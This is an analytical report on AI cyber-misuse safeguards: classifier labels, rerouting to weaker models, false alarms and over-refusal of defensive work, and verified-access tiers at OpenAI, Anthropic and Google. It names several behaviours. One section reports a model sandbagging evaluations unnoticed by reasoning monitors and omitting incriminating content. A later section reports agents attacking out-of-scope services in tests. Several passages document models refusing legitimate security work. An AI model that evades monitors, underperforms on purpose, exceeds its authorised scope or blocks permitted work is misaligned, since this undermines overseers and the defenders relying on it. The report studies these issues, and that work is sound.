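A classifier trained on another model's labels can learn that model's mistakes. If the judge that labelled Iris's training data regularly missed some kind of harm, the probe would have learned to give that harm low scores.

The usual test results wouldn't reveal this, because the test labels came from the same judge. Iris's 93.1% recall means that it flagged 93.1% of the passages the judge labelled harmful. If the judge overlooked a tenth of the truly harmful passages and Iris missed all of those too, Iris's true recall would be 0.9 × 93.1%, or about 84%.

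Mistaken labels also affect any threshold that the developer sets by its share of false alarms. If a harmful session is labelled harmless, a correct alert on it counts as a false alarm. This pushes the developer towards a stricter threshold, which misses more attacks.

The researchers reviewed passages that Iris had flagged and the judge had called harmless, so this review couldn't find harm that both had missed. To find it, human experts would have to review a random sample of unflagged passages. When misuse is rare, they would have to read many harmless passages to find a few mistakes, and they would still disagree about borderline cases.

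### Reasoning that is short or hard to interpret

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have little evidence to examine if the model writes only a few words before acting. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra leaves out incriminating information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the danger may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long, difficult attack would be harder for the model to conceal than a simple one.

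These results come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. They matter most for detecting harmful actions that the model takes on its own. With a human attacker, the requests and the agent's commands are also evidence, whatever the model writes in its reasoning, although commands can be ambiguous. Monitors can read the requests and commands as well as the model's activations. OpenAI says its results show the importance of methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

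### When blocked attackers go elsewhere

A blocked attacker can download an open-weight model, whose weights are public, and run it without a classifier. If that model is good enough for the job, the block has prevented no harm, while defenders on the original service still put up with false alarms.

Many attacks may not need the best model. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools. Anthropic says none of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. AI mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and an attacker may accept a somewhat weaker model to get those benefits.

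Attackers who have to use a weaker model should still succeed less often. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks alone, but 37 to 40% when it could direct GPT-5.2. This shows that a gap in ability can matter a great deal. But both models date from 2025, so the test doesn't measure the present gap. Today's best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

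When blocked attackers switch to a weaker model, the reduction in harm depends on how easily they can try again. Suppose an attack succeeds 40% of the time with a closed model and 10% of the time with an open one. If every blocked attacker switches and tries once, successful attacks fall by three-quarters. If each tries ten times independently, 65% succeed at least once with the open model, compared with 99% with the closed one, a reduction of only about a third.

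Attackers' behaviour suggests that they value the stronger models. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. None of the routes worked. The market in stolen keys for closed models is weaker evidence, because a stolen key also provides free computing and makes an attack look like someone else's work.

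Delay is most useful when defenders use the time to fix flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that this gave defenders an opportunity that might narrow. If defenders patch a flaw before open models can exploit it, the delay prevents those attacks. Organisations that never install the patch gain only a few months before they are exposed.

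## What happens to flagged requests and what false alarms cost

When a request is flagged, the system may do anything from pausing the answer for a second to cutting off a whole company's access. A wrongly flagged defender gets the same treatment as an attacker. The table lists the main responses.

| Response | Example | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for a second check | GPT-5.6's activation classifiers | A short delay | Continue if the second check misses the attack |
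| Block the request | Claude Code in April 2026 | Work stops, and the session may be lost | Reword the request and try again |
| Use a weaker model | Claude Fable 5 | A worse answer | Use whatever help the weaker model gives |
| Apply stricter rules to the account | GPT-6 Astra | More refusals on later work | Open another account |
| Suspend access | OpenAI's API | All work with the model stops | Open another account |

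### Blocking the request

Helton's request to Claude Code was about new settings for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The error message gave "violative cyber content" as the reason for the block and linked to the verification form. It suggested editing the last message or starting a new session and, if the refusals continued, switching to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. It did not identify which part of the request had caused the block.

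Editing the last message doesn't always help. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that once something earlier in a conversation had set off Claude's safeguards, even a simple follow-up could fail, and researchers had to start over. This is a drawback of judging whole exchanges, because the context that exposes a disguised attack can also make an innocent follow-up look suspicious.

On OpenAI's API, a blocked request returns an error with the code "cyber_policy". For organisations whose conversations OpenAI doesn't store, it adds blocks on individual requests. The error can then arrive after part of the answer has streamed, so the customer's software has to handle an incomplete answer. OpenAI has more reason to step in early for these customers because it can't review their conversations later.

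### Handing the work to a weaker model

A developer can also answer a flagged request with a less capable model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected accounts could regain the newer model by joining the trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to replace these account-level checks with checks on individual requests in most cases. With GPT-5.6, it let users retry on a weaker model.

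Anthropic similarly redirects flagged requests from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to an Opus model. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8 for exploit writing, penetration testing, or searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic also checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. A programmer can therefore trigger a fallback just by having Claude open a file.

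Falling back to an older, weaker model is much less disruptive than blocking the request when that model can do the job. But it denies an attacker only the abilities that the older model lacks. That suits Anthropic's stated purpose for Fable 5, which is to keep the public from using Mythos-level abilities. It would be a poor defence against ransomware that the older model could write just as well, so the older model needs its own safeguards.

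### The wrongly flagged Codex users

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a paying user noticed that Codex felt different and was much slower than it had been that morning. The user turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead. The thread, *Ask HN* (2026), also includes a report that the rerouting came back for someone who had already verified their identity.

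A bug apparently caused OpenAI to flag some users for cyber abuse by mistake. OpenAI seems to have fixed the bug quickly, and most of those users got the newer model back without having to do anything. But the error was hard to spot because OpenAI had at first added rerouting notices only to an early test version of its command-line tool. It promised notices in its other products within days. Until then, users of those products had to check the request logs to see which model had answered.

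Silent rerouting makes false alarms harder to correct. A user who gets worse answers may blame the model or the wording of the request, and is unlikely to report a classifier error. A developer that relies on complaints would underestimate its false alarm rate.

Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's limits on requests about developing language models, though its cyber fallbacks were visible. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic gave the advantage of hiding a safeguard as its reason. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one could target requests more narrowly and cause few false alarms. Anthropic later called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and made those fallbacks visible too.

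### Acting against the account

If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may withdraw a customer's access to its API models for cyber work. The restriction lasts seven days unless the customer successfully appeals. If the customer has given each end user an identifier, OpenAI can restrict just one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. One employee's legitimate penetration test could therefore stop the work of colleagues who don't work on security.

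GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher-risk, which is a milder measure than suspension. OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitors examine for these users. But a defender wrongly rated as higher-risk may face refusals on many later tasks, and may not be able to tell whether the account's rating or the request itself caused them.

Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes. In an email of 2 September to a member of its verification programme, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting false positives and said that its team would review the block. A reviewer can consider explanations that weren't in the classifier's input, but the review requires access to the conversation and takes time that a company under attack may not have. Anthropic restricts its programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, partly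 because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated flags.

### Checking an agent's action before it runs

Offline monitoring has some time to catch someone who receives exploit code, because they still have to use it. An agent's tool call can do damage immediately, so a pause, block or fallback has to take effect before the call runs.

OpenAI advises developers to check each proposed call against the approved scope. Their software should deny unauthorised actions and wait for human approval when a change is ambiguous or high-risk. It should also "fail closed", meaning that the action doesn't run if the reviewing system is unavailable. This is safer than letting unchecked commands through, but a fault in the reviewing system can then stop all of the agent's work. OpenAI also recommends separate limits on the files and networks the agent can reach, which still apply if the review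 is wrong.

Stopping an agent halfway can cause damage too. Suppose an agent is replacing a service's passwords, and a classifier blocks it after it cancels the old ones but before it installs the new ones. The service would go offline even though every step was legitimate. For changes like this, reviewing the whole plan before the first step would be better.

OpenAI's separate monitor for unauthorised actions can pause an action in ChatGPT or Codex for the user to review, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can affect long-running agents and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity.

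### What blocks cost defenders

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and did in hours what would usually take days.

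In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who works for Cisco's threat research group, Talos, argues that the switch delayed the response. It may well have, but Hugging Face's account suggests that the delay was modest. Bianco's stronger point is that Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as a business, so it could switch quickly, while most companies couldn't. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready.

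Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models. It also gives OpenAI's results on requests for advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them. The version for defenders in Daybreak Blue, one of OpenAI's access programmes, responded to 2%, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%.

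Daybreak Blue provides Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards. The first two figures show that removing them raised the response rate by only half a percentage point, so nearly all of the remaining refusals must have come from the model's own training. Loosening the classifiers alone would have helped these users very little. The test covered advanced work, so it doesn't measure the refusal rate for everyday defence.

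*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more everyday defensive work, using 2,390 real examples from a US contest in which student teams defend computer networks. The models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. The models also refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems (making them harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

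These figures also measure refusals by the models themselves, not blocks by separate classifiers. But they show how much wording can affect a safeguard even when the meaning stays the same. Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous defensive agent, unlike a person, can't rephrase a refused request.

### What blocks cost ordinary developers

There is much less evidence on how false alarms affect programmers who don't work in security. OpenAI expected its rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and Anthropic acknowledged extra false alarms from Fable 5's new classifier, but neither gave a rate. Even if few requests are rerouted overall, they could make up much of one person's work.

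In the best available measurement, the Iris probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. At that rate, a developer with ten sessions a day would have one flagged about every 18 working days. That would be a nuisance rather than a serious obstacle, but nobody has published a comparable figure for Claude or Codex.

Some users describe much worse experiences. Vaughan (2026) lists complaints that Codex users filed on GitHub, a code-sharing site, including blocks on routine system administration, maintaining code stored on the user's own machine, and writing internal documentation. One user wrote that GPT-5.6's classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive security work. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user says that most of their prompts to an Opus model were blocked. Anthropic's form directed the user to ask Cursor for an exemption,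 but Cursor didn't yet offer one.

The complaints show what kinds of work the classifiers get wrong, but not how often, because people whose work goes smoothly rarely file a report.

### Researchers' objections

*Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports two complaints made the day after Fable 5's launch. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's security group X-Force, said the model rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of Tolmo, an AI security start-up, said it treated a request for secure code as security work and passed it to a weaker model.

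Suiche guessed that the safeguards reacted to keywords. Anthropic's classifiers are more sophisticated than a word list, but they could still have learned to associate security vocabulary with misuse. Anthropic now says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can help with routine security tasks, but it tells users to expect "high fallback rates", which makes the models a poor choice for security workers who need predictable results.

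Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, objects in particular to blocks on exploit work. Anley argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. This strongly supports letting defenders test their own systems, though a classifier still can't identify the system's owner. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), which reports Anley's argument, also describes complaints even from verified users that the same request can get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal on another.

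Others argue that the blocks don't stop attackers. Tim Becker, quoted by PiunikaWeb, says that real threat actors run models on their own machines. Some do, but GTG-1002 used Claude for most of the hands-on work in its espionage campaign. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, worries that the restrictions push law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models. Some would use local models anyway, though. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, says that his company searches for vulnerabilities on local systems to keep the material under its control.

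In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a post on the blog techtipsy, the product engineer Herman Õunapuu describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product under development. Claude Code found a simple flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Õunapuu objected to sending an identity document and waiting days for permission to protect the product. GLM 5.3, running on servers in the EU, confirmed the flaw and helped to fix it. Anthropic says that developers don't need verification for everyday secure coding, so this block was probably a mistake in applying the policy.

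### The case for starting strict

Both companies say they will loosen their safeguards as they learn more. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch and promised to keep adjusting them. Anthropic made a similar promise about its new Fable 5 classifier. Despite the complaint, Suiche thinks it is better to catch too many people at launch and relax the rules over time.

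It makes sense to start with strict safeguards because a developer can lift a block on a defender but can't take back an exploit. Anthropic has loosened some rules, such as the one on searching source code for vulnerabilities. But each more capable model can bring strict safeguards again, so users who always want the latest model may never get the looser rules.

Loosening the classifiers also depends on feedback, which blocked defenders may not provide. An engineer who switches to GLM no longer sends Anthropic examples of harmless work for its classifiers to learn from. If the companies published false alarm rates for security workers separately from those for everyone else, it would be much easier to check whether they are keeping their promise.

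### When a block reveals a flaw

A block can also reveal information about the code the model was examining. *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published by the security company CrowdStrike on 28 October 2026, calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery" and argues that a safeguard's reaction can indicate a problem for defenders to investigate. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in presenting blocks as something experts can interpret, because it sells security products and services, and OpenAI lets it build models from the Daybreak programme into them.

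The idea is plausible, particularly under Anthropic's rule that a search is high-risk if only Fable 5 could find the flaw. If a classifier applied this rule perfectly, a user whose review was blocked would learn that the code contained a flaw other models would miss.

Real classifiers give a much weaker signal. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of files contain a serious flaw, and that a classifier blocks 30% of reviews of those files and 3% of reviews of the rest. A block would raise the chance of a serious flaw from 1% to about 9%, enough to justify a closer look but far from proof. If a wider safety margin raised the two block rates to 60% and 15%, the chance after a block would be only about 4%. More false alarms make each block less informative, but they also interrupt more defenders.

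A refusal shouldn't identify the line of code or the passage that triggered it, because attackers would see that detail too, and it would help people probe the classifier. But the user does need to know that a safeguard intervened, which model answered, whether the concern was cybersecurity, and how to appeal. At launch, Fable 5's notice fell short of this because it said only that the system had flagged the message for "cybersecurity or biology topics". A reference number would let a human reviewer look up the details of the block without showing them to the user. Once a reviewer confirms that the user owns the code, the developer could safely tell the user more.

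## Trusted access for verified security workers

In trusted access programmes, developers check who users are before the work starts and relax the cyber safeguards only for those who pass. This avoids relying on a reviewer to correct the mistake after a classifier blocks legitimate work.

### A category and a credential

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, set out the basic rule a year before the main programmes began. A classifier assigns what the model is writing to a risk category, such as advanced virology or advanced cybersecurity. The system then compares the credentials that the category requires with those the user has verified. If *R*(*c*) is the set of credentials required for category *c*, and *V* is the set the user holds, the system allows the answer only if

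*R*(*c*) ⊆ *V*.

The system allows everyday content for everyone and refuses clearly harmful content regardless of the user's credentials. Credentials affect the decision only for requests between these extremes.

Wybitul suggests starting with just two levels. General programming would need no verification, while cybersecurity beyond basic textbook material would need an organisation's email address and confirmation from an authorised representative that the user belongs there. An outside company that already runs identity checks would verify users. If the classifier indicated with high confidence that an unverified user had asked for high-risk content, the system would refuse and name the verification required. In borderline cases it would continue but keep fuller logs for review.

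Verification gives the system information that an attacker can't simply type into the conversation. A content rule lacks this information, so it can't distinguish attackers from defenders when they send the same request. Verification also lets approved users continue when the classifier wrongly flags their work, so a developer can be stricter with the public. Anthropic has taken this approach. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models "block most cyber work", and security teams that need more access can apply for it.

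The rule still depends on the classifier, because the system checks credentials only after the classifier recognises the category. An attacker who gets past the classifier doesn't need a credential. To fix this, Wybitul proposes building the classifier into the model as small expert modules that each learn from only one risk category. A module switching on would signal that the model was using that kind of knowledge. This part of the proposal is theoretical, and OpenAI and Anthropic use the text classifiers and probes described earlier.

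Verification can greatly change the balance between helping attackers and blocking defenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the people who want help with exploits are attackers, and that a check admits 90% of the defenders and 2% of the attackers. Attackers then make up about 0.12% of the approved group. At the 99-to-1 ratio of harms used earlier, blocking is worthwhile only when attackers exceed 1%, so the developer should not block this group. But if a more capable model raised that ratio to 999 to 1, the threshold would fall to 0.1%, and the same check would fall just short. This is why a developer would demand more evidence before giving access to its stronger tools.

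### What each check establishes

Verification can establish a security worker's identity, competence, authority to test a particular target, or good intent. Most checks establish only one of these.

Identity is the easiest thing to verify. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. These checks tie the application to a real person or company, but only on the day they are done, so login rules are needed to stop other people from using the account later. OpenAI has required hardware security keys (small devices needed to log in) on individual accounts in its programme since 1 September 2026. Anthropic makes members replace their API keys at least every seven days.

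Proving competence takes more evidence. For its offensive tier, Anthropic accepts professional certificates in offensive security, public research, a redacted test report, or credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, depending on the kind of applicant. A skilled criminal could have some of these, but they still make a cover story harder to build, because someone who has never tested a system would have to forge or buy them.

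No check at the time of application can establish that an applicant will have permission to test every future target. A redacted contract shows only that one client once hired the firm. When in-house red teams apply to Anthropic, they confirm advance approval, which is a promise about future tests.

No certificate proves good intent. Background checks can reveal a known criminal record, and legal attestations give the developer grounds to act against someone who lied. Before granting access, the best evidence is probably a long history of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. After granting access, the developer has to judge users by their conduct, which is why both companies monitor them.

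### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users could do higher-risk work, and security teams that needed even more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). OpenAI still barred all of them from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. It expected other developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to have them first.

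Cyber-specific models followed in April, June, August and November. Governments also influenced who got access to general-purpose models. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went to 20 government-approved partners in June, before its public release in July.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI divided access into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents, and OpenAI recommends that most defenders start there. Daybreak Red is for advanced vulnerability research, exploit development and red-teaming. Approved individuals and organisations can join either tier. They verify their identity, sign legal attestations, and accept monitoring and limits on use.

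A company without its own security specialists can hire a firm that has trusted access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners such as Accenture, IBM, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The partner controls the model and agrees on the limits of each job with the client, who never gets direct access. This is a better way to ensure that the work is authorized than an account check, because the system's owner helps set the limits.

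### Removing classifiers and training a more permissive model

Daybreak Blue gives users an ordinary model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the classifiers that screen cyber requests, though the model keeps its trained refusals. Daybreak Red gives them a model that OpenAI has trained to refuse less and to do some specialised work better.

On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, removing the classifiers raised Sol's response rate only from 1.5% to 2%, while the specially trained GPT-5.6-Cyber reached 95%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the June model, completed 57.3%, and OpenAI says researchers had complained about its persistent refusals. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped when asked for a tool to decrypt a browser's saved cookies without the operating system's usual permission prompt. These figures measure how often the models helped, and the help wasn't necessarily correct or safe.

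The two methods also carry different risks. A developer can quickly turn the classifiers back on for an account, and the model's own refusals still offer some protection while they are off. A permissive model, however, is permissive for anyone who gains access to it. Apart from monitoring and the controls around the account, a thief who takes over a Red account would face far fewer barriers to an attack than one who takes over a Blue account.

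A model that refuses fewer requests isn't always better. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at finding new flaws and judging their severity, but scored below Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because some of its reports were shorter. Sol also did best at building full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine within the standard limit of 300 turns. These results contradict *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), which reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task. A defender who mostly reviews code could reasonably prefer Blue even if Red were available.

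### GPT-6 Cyber and the limits of a test

OpenAI took a new approach to authority with GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. It trained the model to stay "within the scope that researchers set", according to the company's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had shown why such limits matter.

OpenAI tested the training by giving the model difficult tasks and surrounding it with supporting services that were deliberately easy to break into. Any attack on those services counted as a violation. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the model committed violations in 0.07% of runs without special safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations with the instructions.

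That is nearly an 80-fold improvement. Without the instructions, there is still about an even chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs, so a company that runs many agents should keep other barriers in place. The training also only keeps the model within the scope it is given. If an attacker lists a hospital's servers as the authorised target, staying within scope means attacking the hospital. The training protects bystanders from a legitimate tester's agent, but it doesn't verify that the tester is legitimate.

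Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by Poireault, welcomes Daybreak's tiers but argues that the important controls are on the user's own network, where a company can see what an agent is doing and limit what it can reach. Goller is right about accidents and honest users, but these controls offer no protection against a dishonest user, because that user owns them.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. It first gave access to GPT-6 Cyber to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, and API requests must come from approved networks by default. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks, create a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, and offer early Astra access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers.

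It isn't clear how much more dangerous the specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is than Astra. OpenAI says it is better at most cyber tasks. Irregular, the outside lab that also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's tests.

### Anthropic's route to three tiers

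Anthropic began with two programmes. Project Glasswing started in April 2026 and gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model for cyber work at the time. The aim was to let them fix important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, and CyberScoop reports that the new organisations came from 15 countries.

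The original Cyber Verification Program was free and reduced the blocks on less capable models, Opus and Sonnet, for approved security workers. Anthropic's approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lists basic penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounty work among the activities that the classifiers would no longer block by default.

In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a user can steer the model freely, and much less likely when the user receives only a specific product, such as a patch. Business customers could therefore scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security, but couldn't ask it for an exploit.

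On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three tiers. All three give access to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, and checking whether reported flaws are real. Organisations and individuals can apply, and there is no default limit on an organisation's users. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm some basic security controls. The security requirements get stricter on 15 December 2026, when long-lived API keys will no longer be allowed and members will need login protection that resists phishing.

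Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, offensive tools and exploit development. It is for organisations only, with up to 75 users. The organisation has to provide evidence of skill and confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic.

Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, as well as research into the most severe techniques. It allows up to 25 users. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test such systems and explain which of their activities Red Team Access would block. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government, although existing Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

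Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized applications. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it while waiting for a decision on a higher one, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

The programme's bans described earlier, such as those on extortion and denial-of-service attacks, apply to everyone, including members in the top tier. So do Anthropic's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology. Members may also still be blocked by mistake from doing work that their tier allows.

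By default, members have to let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans a system that would let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

### Google's equivalent

Google has a similar programme called Fairwind. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority defenders. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that vetted members can use Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's most advanced models, without its cyber guardrails. This arrangement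 is closer to Daybreak Blue than to Red because it removes safeguards from a general model.

The table compares the programmes as of late 2026.

| Access | Open to | What members get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models without the cyber classifiers |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations; GPT-6 Cyber began with selected customers | Models trained for cyber work, with far fewer refusals |
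| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development as well |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Tests of critical systems as well |
| Google, Fairwind | Selected cloud customers, agencies and partners | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |

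### A bug hunter, a testing firm and a power company

Three invented applicants show how the rules work in practice.

The first is a bug hunter who works alone and earns rewards for reporting flaws. Under Anthropic's rules, the hunter signs up for a paid plan, shows a passport, describes the work and should hear back in about two days. Bug bounty work counts as internal use if the hunter does it independently and follows the bounty programme's rules, so the hunter doesn't need client approval. The hunter's authority to test is also unusually clear, because the programme's public rules list the systems anyone may test.

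The hunter runs into difficulty when trying to prove how serious a possible flaw is. Defense Access covers validating a flaw, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't join. Defense Access would probably allow a simple demonstration but might not allow a full chain of exploits. The hunter could register a company. Under the written rules, a security firm of any size meets the evidence requirement if it has a recent CVE credit in its own name, but it would also need an API or Enterprise account and all the security controls. OpenAI is more open here, because individuals can apply for Daybreak Red.

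The second applicant is a testing firm with six employees and no formal accreditation. To join Red Team Access, it needs to have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference with the confidential details removed. A competent firm could assemble this in a day or two, though the background checks and network controls may be more of a burden.

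But this approval covers only the firm's own systems, and the firm's business is testing its clients' systems. It has to apply again to offer a managed service, in which its staff operate Claude and the client sees only finished work that they have reviewed. The second review takes about another week. If reviews meet their target times, the firm could start client work about three weeks after it first applied, but Red Team reviews are running late. If it serves a client before the second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. The second review covers the service as a whole, so it still doesn't confirm that any particular client has agreed to a test.

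The third applicant is a power company with a large security team and a few in-house testers. Most of the team needs only Defense Access, and Anthropic says running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a company for more. For the testers, the company can apply for Red Team Access with proof of its security programme, details of the team, evidence of the testers' skill and its listing in an official register of infrastructure operators. The listing is better evidence of authority than the testing firm can offer, because it ties the company to systems it runs.

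This would let the testers attack the office network. To attack the systems that control the grid, they would need Specialized Access, which involves a review by the US government and has no promised date. If the company hires outside testers, the testing firm has to apply instead. The company could also seek help from the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October to provide models, on-site engineers and threat research to defenders of such control systems. This help may suit a small utility better than running a powerful offensive agent near live equipment.

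### What approved users have found

Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that approved users in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic found 5,500 more by October in its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 of the total had been rated high or critical severity. Anthropic believes the real number is at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of a limited number of partners.

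Shao reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. The exploits could give someone with an ordinary user account on a machine full control of it. This is impressive defensive research, but it also shows what someone could do with a stolen account approved to use the model.

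Finding flaws protects people only once the flaws are fixed. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the project had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only 97. Some of the reports were probably too recent for a fix, but a 6% fix rate suggests that maintainers couldn't keep up. Anthropic itself wrote in October that the work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

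Results are better when experts help write the fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects, from which its teams produced 661 patches. Maintainers had accepted 458 of these, or 69% of the patches and 24% of the findings. Accepted patches measure defensive value much better than a count of flaws does, though users still have to install them.

None of these figures measures how much trusted access contributed. That would require comparing these teams with similar ones using the public models, which can already do some of this work. OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, who says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't solved in weeks. But SpecterOps is a partner in the programme. The newer model was also more capable, so fewer refusals explain only part of the difference.

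There is even less evidence about the screening itself. Anthropic's programme rules and OpenAI's Daybreak announcements don't include the number of applicants the companies have rejected or approved users they have later removed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the checks catch attackers or mostly delay defenders.

### Stolen and misused accounts

The most serious security objection is that approved accounts are attractive targets for theft. The hacktivist who attacked European organisations with stolen API keys got ordinary access to a model. A key stolen from an approved red team would have provided much more access. CSO Online (2026) mentioned reports of unauthorised access to Mythos in April, when Anthropic had opened it to only a few dozen partners, but gave no details.

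The security rule that keys expire every seven days would have forced the hacktivist to steal a new one several times in a month-long campaign. Anthropic's two higher tiers don't allow API keys at all, and OpenAI's network restrictions would make a stolen GPT-6 Cyber login useless from most places. An intruder already inside an approved company's network would be much harder to stop, because the requests would come from an approved network and probably an approved device.

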